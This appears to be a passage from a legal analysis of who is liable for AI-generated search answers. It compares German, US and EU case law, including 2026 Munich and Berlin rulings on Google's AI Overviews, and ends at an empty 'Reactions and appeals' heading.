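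In a 2009 copyright case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a recipe site, whose users had uploaded someone else's photographs of food, had adopted the content as its own. The site's staff checked recipes for completeness and correctness before publishing them, and the operator put its emblem, a chef's hat, on the pictures. The court reached this result even though readers could see that the recipes came from users. In 2017 it held that a clinic review portal had adopted a patient's review. After the clinic complained, the operator decided which passages to change, delete or keep without asking the patient, and told the clinic so. In both cases, people had examined the particular text and made decisions about it.

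Google's autocomplete raised a harder problem because a program produced the words. In 2010 the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He and his company sued, saying that he had no connection with Scientology and that nobody was investigating him for fraud. The courts in Cologne dismissed the claim. The suggestions depended largely on what other people had searched for, so on one view they only reflected other users' interests.

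The Federal Court of Justice disagreed in May 2013, in case VI ZR 269/12. In its view, a user who sees a name completed with "fraud" expects some factual connection between the two, and if none exists the suggestion can violate the person's rights. The court also held that the suggestions were Google's own content because Google's software had generated them, so the statutory protection for companies that transmit or store other people's information did not apply.

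But the judges faulted Google only for failing to take adequate precautions against suggestions that violated people's rights, not for developing and using the software. Google had no general duty to check suggestions in advance, and had to act only once it learned of an unlawful one. The court sent the case back to Cologne to apply this rule.

A machine's words can therefore count as a company's own content even if the company becomes liable for them only after notice. Anyone who argues that a company should not answer for an output before receiving a complaint can cite the 2013 ruling. But the ruling is a less certain guide to a model that writes whole paragraphs, because a search suggestion is only a few words long and users had typed similar combinations before.

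In February 2018, in case VI ZR 489/16, the court ruled for Google in a dispute over ordinary search results. A couple who had helped to set up an internet forum had quarrelled with members of other forums, who posted insults about them. The couple wanted Google to stop listing the pages and to install a filter to block new ones. The court called for restraint in finding that a company has adopted other people's content as its own. It held that Google had not adopted these pages, because its programs had searched the web and indexed what they found, and Google had neither written the posts nor visibly taken responsibility for them.

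Google's duties began only when it received specific notice of an obvious violation, meaning one clear at first glance. The court's examples included child pornography, calls for violence and an obvious confusion of two people. Many insults are not obvious violations because their lawfulness depends on what happened between the parties, and the search engine usually has no contact with the author, who could explain. The broader policy reason for the rule, according to Vetrugno in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, is that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and a general duty to monitor everything they find would put them at risk.

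The Munich court that ruled on AI Overviews in 2026 had to decide whether this leniency extends to text the search engine writes itself.

### Section 230 and the word "another"

American law treated online services differently. In 1995, shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts. He received a flood of abusive calls and complained to AOL, but more messages appeared. His position was much like Isabelle's, and under *Hellar* a jury could have asked whether AOL had reacted quickly enough. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the suit. The judges reasoned that if each complaint could create liability, services would delete whatever anybody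 complained about.

Under Section 230(c)(1), which Congress passed in 1996, courts may not treat a provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because the protection covers only information from "another" provider, a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing information cannot claim protection for it. The protection also does not extend to some areas of law, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

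Almost every website does something to the material it shows, so courts needed a way to separate ordinary handling from development. Many use the "material contribution" test from the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. Under this test, a service helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates, required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court denied the site protection for those questions and answers, which allegedly violated housing discrimination law. The site kept its protection for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked.

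The test leaves little room for adoption after the fact. In *Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment Recordings* (2014), a teacher and cheerleader sued a gossip site over posts that visitors had submitted. The site's operator had chosen the posts for publication and added mocking comments. The trial judge thought the operator had lost his protection by adopting the posts, and a jury awarded $338,000. The Sixth Circuit reversed and expressly rejected the adoption theory, because comments added later could not have made the original posts defamatory. The Ninth Circuit would not have faced this obstacle in holding a company to an appraisal it had used, because adoption under evidence law depends on whether a party accepted a statement, whereas protection under Section 230 depends on who created it.

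If a generative AI model accurately summarizes a false newspaper article, the company can argue that the falsehood came from the newspaper and that the summary did not contribute materially to it. This argument is much harder to make when the model invents the accusation. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also rejects a defense under subsection (c)(2), which protects good-faith moderation, because a company that generates text is not moderating someone else's.

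The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* questions whether the definition of "information content provider" fits generative output, given how hard it is to identify a speaker. But the definition is broad, since a developer needs to be responsible only "in part" for the content. The magazine Reason describes the question as hotly debated and offers a simpler reading, in which the chatbot is the information content provider and therefore the speaker. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the statute's principal drafters, have said they do not think it covers generative AI, but courts interpret the words Congress enacted and need not follow the drafters' views.

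So far the courts have dealt mostly with related questions. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a division among rulings of the federal trial court for northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the judge held that a website did not lose its Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate content. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), where AI tools allegedly enhanced or revised advertisements, the court was willing to treat the result as outside Section 230. These decisions are more consistent than they first appear, because a program that removes a post leaves the remaining posts as users wrote them, while a program that rewrites an advertisement may supply the misleading part.

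A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), compares *Bouck* with *Suddeth v. Meta*, a ruling from the same month. Meta kept its Section 230 protection in *Suddeth* because the plaintiffs complained about algorithms that amplified content. The *Bouck* plaintiffs won the ruling on AI, but in June the court dismissed their case as preempted by federal securities law, so that ruling will not lead to a trial.

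Some courts use a looser standard than material contribution to deny Section 230 immunity. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on the same blog, reports a case in which the defendant, Chabot, had republished an article about the plaintiff, Frazier. The court would not grant immunity on the limited record, and added that a defendant who "contributes to and shapes" the content has no immunity. The post calls this exception illogical, and the criticism has some merit, because every editor shapes content and the statute protects publishers. If more courts adopted the looser standard, a company would probably lose immunity even for an accurate AI summary, since summarizing shapes content.

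Congress has not settled the matter. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection (Fortune, 2025). Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune he expected courts to keep extending Section 230 as far as possible. But in a July 2026 article, two attorneys at Munger, Tolles & Olson suggest that courts have become more reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least when a defendant asks for dismissal at the start of a case (summarized in the firm's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

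Losing at that stage has become more expensive. In August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel held in *California v. Meta*, a social media case, that a company cannot immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 immunity. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, criticizes the ruling on the grounds that platforms will face long and costly lawsuits. The same would apply to a company that relies on Section 230 for an AI answer, and it may settle rather than pay for years of litigation before it can appeal.

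### The European hosting exemption

European law has never protected online services as broadly as Section 230 does. Under Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, and now Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service is not liable for illegal content it stores at a user's request, as long as it does not know the content is illegal or acts quickly once it does. A European website that ignored complaints like Zeran's could therefore lose the exemption. To qualify, the service must also have a neutral role. On June 16, 2026, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how an algorithm can end that neutrality.

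The relevant half of the judgment in case C-190/24 concerned Coyote System, a French driving assistance company. Its users report roadside checks, which it rebroadcasts to other drivers. A French decree allows the authorities to prohibit such broadcasts for a limited time in a limited area, so that drivers do not learn where certain police operations are. Coyote challenged the decree, arguing that it only hosted information from its users.

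According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), the Court asked whether the provider's conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive". Knowledge and control are separate grounds for losing the exemption, so a provider that controls the stored information loses the exemption even if, because of automation, nobody there knows what the information is. The provider doesn't have to intervene in individual messages. It is enough that its algorithm goes beyond categorizing and indexing information and determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the information goes out.

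Not knowing about a statement has so far helped companies. In *Hellar* the owners answered for the writing because their bartender knew about it, and in the German search cases Google's duties began when someone notified it. Under the Court's reasoning, however, a company that designed the system cannot rely on its ignorance of each message. The rule also differs sharply from American law on ranking. Meta kept its Section 230 protection in *Suddeth* against complaints about amplification, while a European host might lose its exemption for using a similar algorithm. American courts are divided on this, since the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's algorithmic recommendations can be its own speech.

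Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Conventus Law's *The End of the Hosting Defence as We Know It* suggests that any automatic system for recommending or moderating content may remove the exemption. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* reads it more narrowly, stressing that for the exemption to be lost, the algorithm must determine dissemination in the interest of the provider or its service. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) also points out that the Court did not treat every use of an algorithm as control. The narrow reading fits the exception for categorizing and indexing better, but it does little to help a large platform, whose ranking system usually serves its own interest.

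The judgment interprets the old directive. Simkins expects the reasoning to matter under the DSA, which took over the exemption, but the Court has not yet applied it there. The CJEU's press release, *Information society services* (2026), carries the subheading that providers "are liable for the content and information they control". That goes further than the ruling needs to, because a provider without the exemption faces the ordinary law of its country, and a claimant must still prove a violation under that law.

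The hosting exemption covers information that a user of the service has provided. A person who types a question does not provide the false sentence that comes back, so the exemption is hard to apply to an AI answer even before the question of control arises. Nineteen days before the *Coyote* judgment, the Munich regional court refused Google the exemption for AI Overviews because it considered them Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). Control may matter more for a company that claims to pass on a provider's text or extracts from other websites. Such a company would have to show that it did not determine what its users saw, which is difficult if it chose the system, wrote its instructions and decided where on the page the answer would appear.

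## The Munich ruling that AI Overviews are Google's own statements

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints. On January 20, 2026, a Google search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Ja" (yes). According to the overview, Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices and people often perceived it as a scam. The overview listed supposed warning signs: customers unknowingly ended up in paid subscriptions and received further demands after paying, nobody answered the phone, and the firm kept changing its name to avoid being identified. It also included advice, such as objecting to demands by registered mail, and ended with a warning to be extremely careful.

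The text confused the publisher with unrelated companies. A second search on January 26 produced another answer that began with "Ja". It listed one of those companies as an alias of Verlagshaus24 and described surprise invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about someone else and did not mention the publisher.

On February 2 the publisher's lawyers sent Google a warning letter, also by email, demanding that it stop and sign a promise to pay a penalty if the text reappeared. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed to an online form. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through the form. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later, the same search produced different overviews, with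 a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

The publishing house and a subsidiary applied for an interim injunction. Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) heard the case, 26 O 869/26, on April 23 and granted most of the application on May 28.

### A claim that does not depend on fault

German law protects a company's standing as a business through a "corporate personality right". A company whose right is violated can demand that the interferer (*Störer*) stop, even if the interferer was not at fault. Because the publishers were asking for an order and not damages, they did not have to prove negligence, which a private plaintiff in an American defamation case ordinarily must prove.

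A direct interferer causes the violation by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to somebody else's violation. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because it ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information. As an indirect interferer, it would have had to act only after being notified of an obvious violation, and it said that neither the letter nor the form had shown one. It argued that it could not know whether the publishers had links to the other companies.

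The court first dealt with three European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation protects only natural persons, and the AI Act offers people in the publishers' position only a complaint to a regulator. The Digital Services Act leaves national courts free to order a service to end a violation, so its hosting exemption would not by itself have prevented an injunction. The important question was therefore whether Google was a direct or an indirect interferer. The court also refused to apply the exemption, which would matter more if the publishers sued for damages.

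### Google's words and Google's claims

The court first considered the language of the overviews. A results page shows links and short extracts, but the overviews summarized and evaluated the search results in new words. The opening "Ja" ("Yes") confirmed the suspicion in the query, which a list of links does not do. The overviews also had a summary, a list of the scam's features and a set of recommendations, a structure that none of the linked pages used.

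This argument applies to almost any AI Overview, since a model normally composes its text instead of copying it. The court also made a narrower argument, introduced with "above all", that the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or claimed that they frequently switched between those names. The court added that an ordinary search would probably not have listed the law firm's article, or at least not first, because it did not mention the publishers.

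The second argument is stronger, because Google cannot have passed on an accusation that nobody had made. It is also easier to apply, since a court needs only to compare the overview with the pages it cites, without deciding how much rewording turns a summary into a new statement.

Nobody at Google had written the sentences, but the court attributed them to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google had influence over what the AI offered and over its algorithms. The court added that Google was the "provider" under the AI Act's definition, although it had just held that the Act did not govern the claim.

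The court described Google's control over its system and did not ask whether Google could have foreseen this particular mistake. It did not need to, because an interferer is liable without fault. This reasoning fits a company that is both provider and deployer better than it fits a dental practice that introduces a purchased chatbot and offers it to patients but has little or no influence over the algorithms. Vetrugno nevertheless concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. Other courts may go that far, but the Munich court relied on a degree of control that many deployers lack.

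### Why the earlier Google rulings did not protect it

Google relied on the Federal Court of Justice's rulings on search results (2018) and autocomplete (2013), both of which made Google's duties depend on notice. The 2018 ruling rested partly on a search engine's lack of contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich court answered that Google could check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing its text with the pages the overview drew on, if necessary through automatic controls. Here a comparison would have revealed the error, because the article Google listed as a source was about another company.

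The other main reason for the 2018 ruling was that the internet depends on search engines. The Munich court accepted this but held that the internet does not depend on AI Overviews, because the links already make the mass of data usable. Many people may find an overview convenient, but they can search without one. Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that they had offered no evidence for this.

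The court described an autocomplete suggestion as part of a question, whereas an overview formulates an answer. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* suggests that the autocomplete term "scam" probably contributed to the finding against Google, but the judgment gives little support for this. The court mentioned the term when deciding that the application was precise enough and that the overviews had really appeared. When distinguishing the autocomplete ruling, it said the dispute was not about the suggested word.

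Finally, the court reasoned that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites over the false connection, because those owners had never asserted it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people would have no effective remedy against a statement whose falsity became clear only after a closer look. PPC Land, a trade news site, considers this the most consequential passage of the judgment.

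This is a good argument against limiting Google's duty to obvious violations. It is a weaker argument for liability before any complaint, because a duty to examine every complaint properly would also give the victim a remedy. It also depends on the claim being new, because if a linked page contains the accusation, the victim can sue whoever wrote it.

### Links, warnings and front-page readers

Google also argued that a sensible user would understand from the links beside the text that the summary rested on other people's pages, so Google was not visibly taking responsibility for the content or adopting it. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users could check the summary through the links and generally knew that they had to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly.

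The court rejected the first part on the facts. The summary evaluated and combined other people's pages rather than relying only on them, and none of those pages contained the connection with the other companies. On the second part, the court accepted that users might be able to check an overview and might know that they should. But the fact that users could disprove a statement through further research does not normally free anyone from liability for making it.

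The court took this principle from German press law, which recognizes the *Titelseitenleser*, the reader who looks only at the front page. If a headline makes a complete statement by itself, the publisher is responsible for it, even if the article inside gives a different picture. German courts have applied the same rule to teasers, the short texts on websites and in apps that lead to longer articles. The court held that an AI Overview is likewise complete in itself. It found no sign in the text that the content might be unreliable, so users ordinarily had no reason to check. It also observed that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and opened every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

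The comparison is imperfect because a magazine publisher controls both the headline and the article and can make them agree, while Google does not control the pages it links to. The difference matters little here because the mistake was in the text Google did control.

The finding that nothing signaled unreliability is more open to question. The heading "Übersicht mit KI" showed readers that AI was involved, and a symbol beside it opened a box with information about the source. TCI Law reports that overviews now end with a note, in gray type smaller than the main text, that AI responses may include mistakes. The judgment does not mention such a note, and TCI Law could not tell whether it was already there in January. The firm doubts that such an inconspicuous note would limit Google's duties to cases where it had received notice, and proposes a prominent warning at the start of the overview.

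Such a warning would weaken the court's point that users had no reason to check. The rest of its reasoning would still hold, because users would still be reading a sentence that appears in no source, and only Google could change the system.

### From adoption to authorship

The court began with the *Zu-eigen-machen* test for adopting someone else's content, and repeated the Federal Court of Justice's call for restraint in applying it. It then found that the overviews were Google's own statements. Its reasons mostly concern who produced the overviews, since a company does not need to adopt content it produced itself.

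Vetrugno describes the result as "authorship rather than retrieval" but puts the German term for adoption in parentheses, which combines two different ideas. Under an adoption test, a company can point to links, labels and layout as evidence of what readers think it endorses. These count for much less if the court has decided that the company wrote the text. The call for restraint also no longer applies, since it concerns other people's content. This explains how Google could lose even if its links signaled some distance from the text.

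The distinction matters when a summary is accurate but its source is wrong. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, and an AI Overview accurately summarizes the article. The court's main argument no longer applies because the claim is not new. The restaurant can sue the newspaper, and comparing the overview with the article would reveal no error. The only remaining argument for treating the overview as Google's own statement is that it uses Google's own words and structure.

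One part of the judgment suggests that this could be enough. Some of the claims against Verlagshaus24, such as that it did not unlock digital content customers had paid for, had some basis in online complaints, and Google submitted negative reviews and forum posts as evidence. The court said that Google had to prove the claims because they could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, and that a few reviews by unknown users did not prove them. Google had also not shown that it, or its AI, had examined the reviews at all. Nor could Google argue that it had merely linked to the reviews, because it had made the claims its own by writing statements based on them in words they did not contain.

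Here the court did find adoption, and it gave rewording as the reason. A court that followed this passage would probably also prohibit the false sentence about the restaurant, at least after a complaint. But the passage is short, and it concerns a summary that was not entirely faithful. If a customer writes that nobody answered the phone, an overview that calls the company unreachable by telephone turns one experience into a claim about how the company operates.

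The court also did not consider whether attributing a claim to a source would help Google. It found the claims at issue in the first overview, which stated them without attribution. The second overview introduced similar complaints with "Viele Betroffene berichten" (many of those affected report). A summary that reads "according to the newspaper, the restaurant failed an inspection" is much closer to a report of someone else's claim, and the call for restraint would be stronger there.

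The court classified the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, because fact and judgment were inseparable in it. German constitutional law protects even harsh or unfounded opinions, but this one lost mainly because it depended on the false connection with the other companies. Although the court treated the overview as Google's own statement, it gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. The court also considered AI search mainly a commercial activity for Google and at most secondarily a contribution to public debate.

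Google was therefore responsible for the statement as its own but received little free-speech protection for it as its own opinion. The two positions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for a product that does not express its views. They show that the court used "own statement" to assign responsibility, not to describe what Google believed. A company that wanted full free-speech protection for its outputs would have to endorse them as its own views, which would make it harder to argue that it had not adopted them.

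### What the court left open about notice

The judgment is less strict than its classification of Google as a direct interferer suggests. A direct interferer ordinarily has to answer for a violation whether or not anyone has complained. But the court raised the possibility that Google would have to check a particular statement only after someone had pointed out that it might be unlawful. It did not decide the point, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The court did reject limiting Google's responsibility to obvious violations.

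The editors' headnotes to the judgment state that Google is liable as a direct interferer and do not mention this reservation. TCI Law also reads the ruling as a rejection of notice and takedown, and asks how Google could prevent errors that nobody has reported. A system that avoided every negative statement about companies and individuals would be useless to someone checking whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt. The concern is fair, but the ruling may not require Google to go that far. PPC Land correctly notes that the question of notice is still open.

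A later case also left the question unsettled. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order of September 24, 2026, from the regional court in Aachen (8 O 268/26) on AI Mode, a section of Google Search in which AI writes a detailed answer. A doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital learned from a colleague that a search for his name and "Freistellung" (release from duties) falsely attributed to him another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. He complained the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter also failed.

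The Aachen court prohibited three versions of the text in interim proceedings. It explicitly followed the Munich ruling, holding Google responsible because Google provided the AI search and could check the search's statements. It also relied on the two complaints, and remarked that Google could have discovered the mistake by presenting the doctor's objections to its own AI. In both cases, the false claims had reappeared after Google received a specific complaint. Neither court had to decide what Google owes someone who sues without complaining first.

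Google also argued in Munich that the dispute was over because a machine-learning revision had removed the text. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty, and the algorithms might produce the statements again. Outputs vary from one query to the next, so a sentence's disappearance is weak evidence that it is gone for good. The order applies to the claims as they appeared in the two overviews. It is not limited to German territory, and each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000.

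### What the publishers lost, and the appeal

The court refused two parts of the application, one of which concerned the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt-collection agency. The court treated this as a factual claim but did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not address it. Attributing a statement to Google does not make it unlawful, and the ordinary questions about truth and harm still apply.

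The other part concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts dubiously. The court found this claim in neither overview and treated it as a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves, which it could not prohibit. This is hard to reconcile with the judgment's own screenshot of the first overview, where the last sentence describes a well-known scheme in almost the same words as the claim. The court may have taken that sentence to describe the scheme and not the publishers, but it did not say so. Google has to pay 80 percent of the court costs, and the two publishers 10 percent each.

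The ruling is also provisional. In interim proceedings, the parties only have to show that their factual claims are credible, for example through sworn statements. A court can examine the dispute fully in main proceedings unless Google accepts the order as final. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on June 12 that Google intended to appeal. Google had one month to appeal to the higher regional court, but TCI Law did not know whether it had, and Bavaria's official database lists no appeal court for the judgment. German interim proceedings end at the higher regional court, so this dispute could reach the Federal Court of Justice only through main proceedings. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to address the broader question sooner, in a chatbot case from Hamm.

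Until then, the Munich ruling has only the authority of a regional court. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle be unlawful under competition law, but it dismissed a surgeon's case because the summary was not false. The law firm SKW Schwarz points out that LG Berlin II (2026) took a different approach to Google's AI features in a trademark case.

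## The Berlin ruling on the same kind of feature in a trademark case

On June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, another German regional court, LG Berlin II, found that Google had not adopted its AI answers as its own (case 52 O 62/26 eV). The dispute was about *Duftzwillinge* ("scent twins"), cheaper perfumes that imitate the smell of a famous brand. A company in a perfume and cosmetics group, authorized by the trademark owners to sue in its own name, objected that Google's AI named imitations of its perfumes and linked to the shops that sold them. It applied for an interim injunction in January 2026. The court refused the injunction and ordered the company to pay the costs.

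The published judgment omits the search operator's name and gives only its seat, Dublin. *From Berlin with caution* (Haigh, 2026) and SKW Schwarz both name Google. The judges also treated the operator as a party to a 2010 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union whose partly blacked-out title ends in "France". That ruling is *Google France*, the leading European case on search engine advertising.

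### Two features and a list of perfumes

The application covered both the AI Overview and AI Mode, which differ mainly in how a user reaches them:

| | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| How the user gets it | It appears by default, ahead of the search results | The user switches it on in a tab, before or after a search, or opens it directly |
| Sources on the page | Links in the text, a box of source pages with extracts and preview images, and the ordinary results | Links in the text and a similar box of source pages |
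| Follow-up questions | None described | The user can keep asking |
| Advertising in this case | "Sponsored products" above the text for some searches | None described |

A search for "nenne mir Duftzwillinge" (name scent twins for me) returned an explanation of the term and a list of well-known examples and brands. When the search included the name of one of the company's perfumes, the overview listed firms that imitated that perfume and linked to their websites. Sponsored products above some overviews included both the original perfumes and the imitations.

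The company wanted the court to forbid these mentions regardless of Google's source. It stated three times in its filings that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after learning of someone else's violation. The court therefore had to decide only whether Google itself violated the trademarks by showing the text. The ruling does not decide what Google would have to do after a complaint.

### The arguments on adoption

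The perfume company argued that Google was creating new content of its own, because it controlled the algorithms and decided how the results appeared. As a fallback, it argued that Google had adopted the texts by building them into its search page and displaying them prominently. It said readers would take the texts for Google's because Google had neither distanced itself from them nor marked them as other people's statements. The company also pointed out that Google trained the AI, chose which websites to index, placed the overview above the ordinary results and showed advertisements for imitations next to it.

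Google replied that it only summarized what was on other websites. It said that users knew they were using a search engine and that an AI had written the text, and that the links showed them where the information came from. Google also said that it had not adopted the texts because it did not actively approve them.

That last point has some support in the German cases on the recipe site and the clinic portal, where people had examined the particular text. But if adoption always required approval, a company could never adopt the output of a system that nobody supervises, however the company presented it. The German test also depends on what a reader would conclude, and a reader cannot see whether anyone approved a text. The court did not rely on the argument.

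### When a company uses a brand name

The EU Trade Mark Regulation allows a trademark owner to forbid others to use the sign in trade without consent, including in advertising. A company does not necessarily use a brand name that appears on its website. The EU court has held that a platform uses a sign only if it plays an active part, has direct or indirect control over the use, and uses the sign in its own commercial communication. The court requires control because only someone who is able to stop the use can comply with an order to stop it.

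Commercial communication means promoting one's own business, goods or services. In *Google France*, advertisers had bought other firms' brand names as keywords so that their own advertisements appeared when somebody searched for those brands. The EU court held that the advertisers might be using the brands but Google was not, even though it earned money from the arrangement. In a 2022 case brought by the shoe designer Christian Louboutin, however, the court held that Amazon could itself be using a brand when outside sellers offered goods on its site, if an ordinary user might think Amazon was the seller. The court considered it relevant that Amazon presented its own offers and the outside sellers' offers in the same way, put its logo on all of them, and stored and shipped goods for the outside sellers.

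The Berlin judges thought it far-fetched that a user would connect a search engine with the perfumes in its answers in this way. People expect a search engine to cover as much of the web as possible, and one that favored its business partners would disappoint them. The court also applied *Google France* to the sponsored products. If payment for advertisements does not make a brand name part of Google's own communication, the court saw no reason why displaying those advertisements around an AI text should.

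As part of the same reasoning, the court held that Google did not present the texts as its own, adopt them or visibly take responsibility for them. It found that a reasonably attentive user recognizes "a new search result format" (*ein neues Suchergebnisformat*), in which the AI condenses what the search has found, and does not expect Google to create content. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the text, even if the AI did not expressly refer to the source it was summarizing. On that view, a summary does not need words such as "according to the seller's website", at least when links appear beside it.

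### Who controls the answer

The court also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content of the answers. The content depended on which third-party information matched the user's query, according to patterns the AI had recognized. Google did not influence the choice of sources, and the company suing it had pointed to no sign that the AI preferred the websites of Google's advertisers.

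This is the weakest part of the judgment. The court itself recorded that the AI follows the system's instructions for summarizing the pages it retrieves, and somebody at Google must have set those instructions. *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* (The Decoder) objects that the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and determines how an answer is structured and where it appears. Bridgeman (2026), a commentator for a trademark solicitor's firm, adds in *When an AI Search Engine Mentions Your Brand, Who Is Actually Speaking?* that AI search systems rank websites and assess which are reliable, but leaves open whether this amounts to legally relevant control.

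The court tried to distinguish its case from *Ortlieb I* (2018), an earlier German case about a shopping site's internal search engine. The Federal Court of Justice had held the site's operator responsible partly because its software chose the results by automatically analyzing customers' behavior. It is hard to see why automatically analyzing customers' behavior counts as the operator's own choice if automatically analyzing web pages does not. The better distinction is that the shopping site used the brand names in its own sales communication, which Google did not.

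The finding also fits poorly with the reason for requiring control, which is that only a company with control can obey an order to stop. Google could presumably stop an overview from appearing when somebody searches for imitations of a particular perfume, so it could obey such an order. The argument that Google was not using the trademark in its own commercial communication is a much stronger ground for refusing the injunction, since Google does not sell perfume.

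### Unfair competition

The company also relied on German unfair competition law, arguing that the answers presented the imitations as equivalent, cheaper alternatives. It could bring this claim only as a competitor of Google, and the court held that it was not one because it sold perfume and Google ran a search engine. The court contrasted Google with a hotel review portal that also sold hotel bookings and so competed for customers with the hotels its users reviewed.

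A company can also become a competitor by promoting someone else's sales. But Google had no contract to name the imitators, was not paid for doing so and took no share of their sales. Any advantage to them was a side effect of answering the question. Google did earn money from the sponsored products, but the court treated these as separate from the AI text. That is a clear legal distinction, although users see the advertisements directly above a text about the same imitations. Under the SEC's guidance on company websites, by comparison, screen layout is one sign of endorsement.

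Because the claim failed at this stage, the court did not decide whether an AI answer can be an unlawful comparison between an original and its imitation.

### The default overview and the opt-in mode

The court reached the same result for both features and gave nearly the same reasons. It relied on the links, extracts and preview images in each. For the overview alone, it also relied on the overview's position before the search results.

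The perfume company had cited the overview's prominent position as a sign that Google stood behind the text. The court drew the opposite conclusion, apparently because text at the top of a list of results looks like a summary of the list. That reasoning is plausible for users who scroll down but less convincing for those who read the overview and stop. The Decoder thinks most users stop there, though it cites no figures.

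On this reasoning, the default version is slightly easier to defend than the version a user has to switch on. One might expect the reverse, because someone who opens AI Mode has chosen to ask an AI and may be more aware of its limits. But AI Mode also looks less like a list of search results and more like a conversation with Google's assistant, which would count against Google. The court discussed neither point, so its decision is weak authority on whether a user's choice to switch on an AI feature matters.

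### How far the two rulings conflict

The outcomes in Munich and Berlin can both be right, because the courts applied different tests. A magazine that publishes a guide to cheap alternatives to a famous perfume wrote the guide itself, but it is not using the brand to sell its own perfume. The Berlin court could therefore have refused the injunction even if it had agreed with Munich that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. The court's remarks on adoption support the result but are not essential to it.

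The facts also differed. According to SKW Schwarz, the perfume answers stayed largely within what the ordinary search results showed, while the Munich overviews connected the publishers with companies that no source had linked to them. The Berlin court's explanation that an answer depends on what third parties have published cannot account for a claim that no third party published. The Munich court worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google were not liable for the false connection, whereas trademark owners, as Bridgeman points out, may be able to pursue the websites that supplied the comparison.

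SKW Schwarz therefore considers the rulings "not necessarily contradictory". It reads them to mean that the more an output evaluates and the further it departs from its sources, the more likely the provider is to be responsible for it. This is a sensible way to reconcile the cases, but it goes beyond what the Berlin judges wrote. They did not compare the answers with their sources sentence by sentence or cite the Munich ruling.

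The two courts disagree about control. LG München I attributed the overviews to Google because only Google had influence over the AI and its algorithms, whereas the Berlin court found that Google did not steer what the answers contained. These findings are easier to reconcile if Google controls the system but not each answer, but only the Munich court treated control of the system as sufficient for attribution.

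The courts also made different assumptions about users. The Berlin court assumed an attentive user who understands that the text comes from other websites, while the Munich court assumed a user who receives a complete answer and has no reason to check it. Both can be true of the same person, since someone can know that a text summarizes other websites and still believe it. Neither court supported its assumption by citing evidence of how users actually read these texts.

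The conflict would matter most for an accurate summary of a false source, such as the newspaper report about the restaurant's hygiene inspection. Under the Berlin reasoning, the statement would remain the newspaper's, and the restaurant would have to turn to the newspaper or perhaps notify Google. The Munich court's remarks about reworded reviews suggest that Google would also be responsible for the claim. Neither court had to decide such a case.

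### Reactions and appeals

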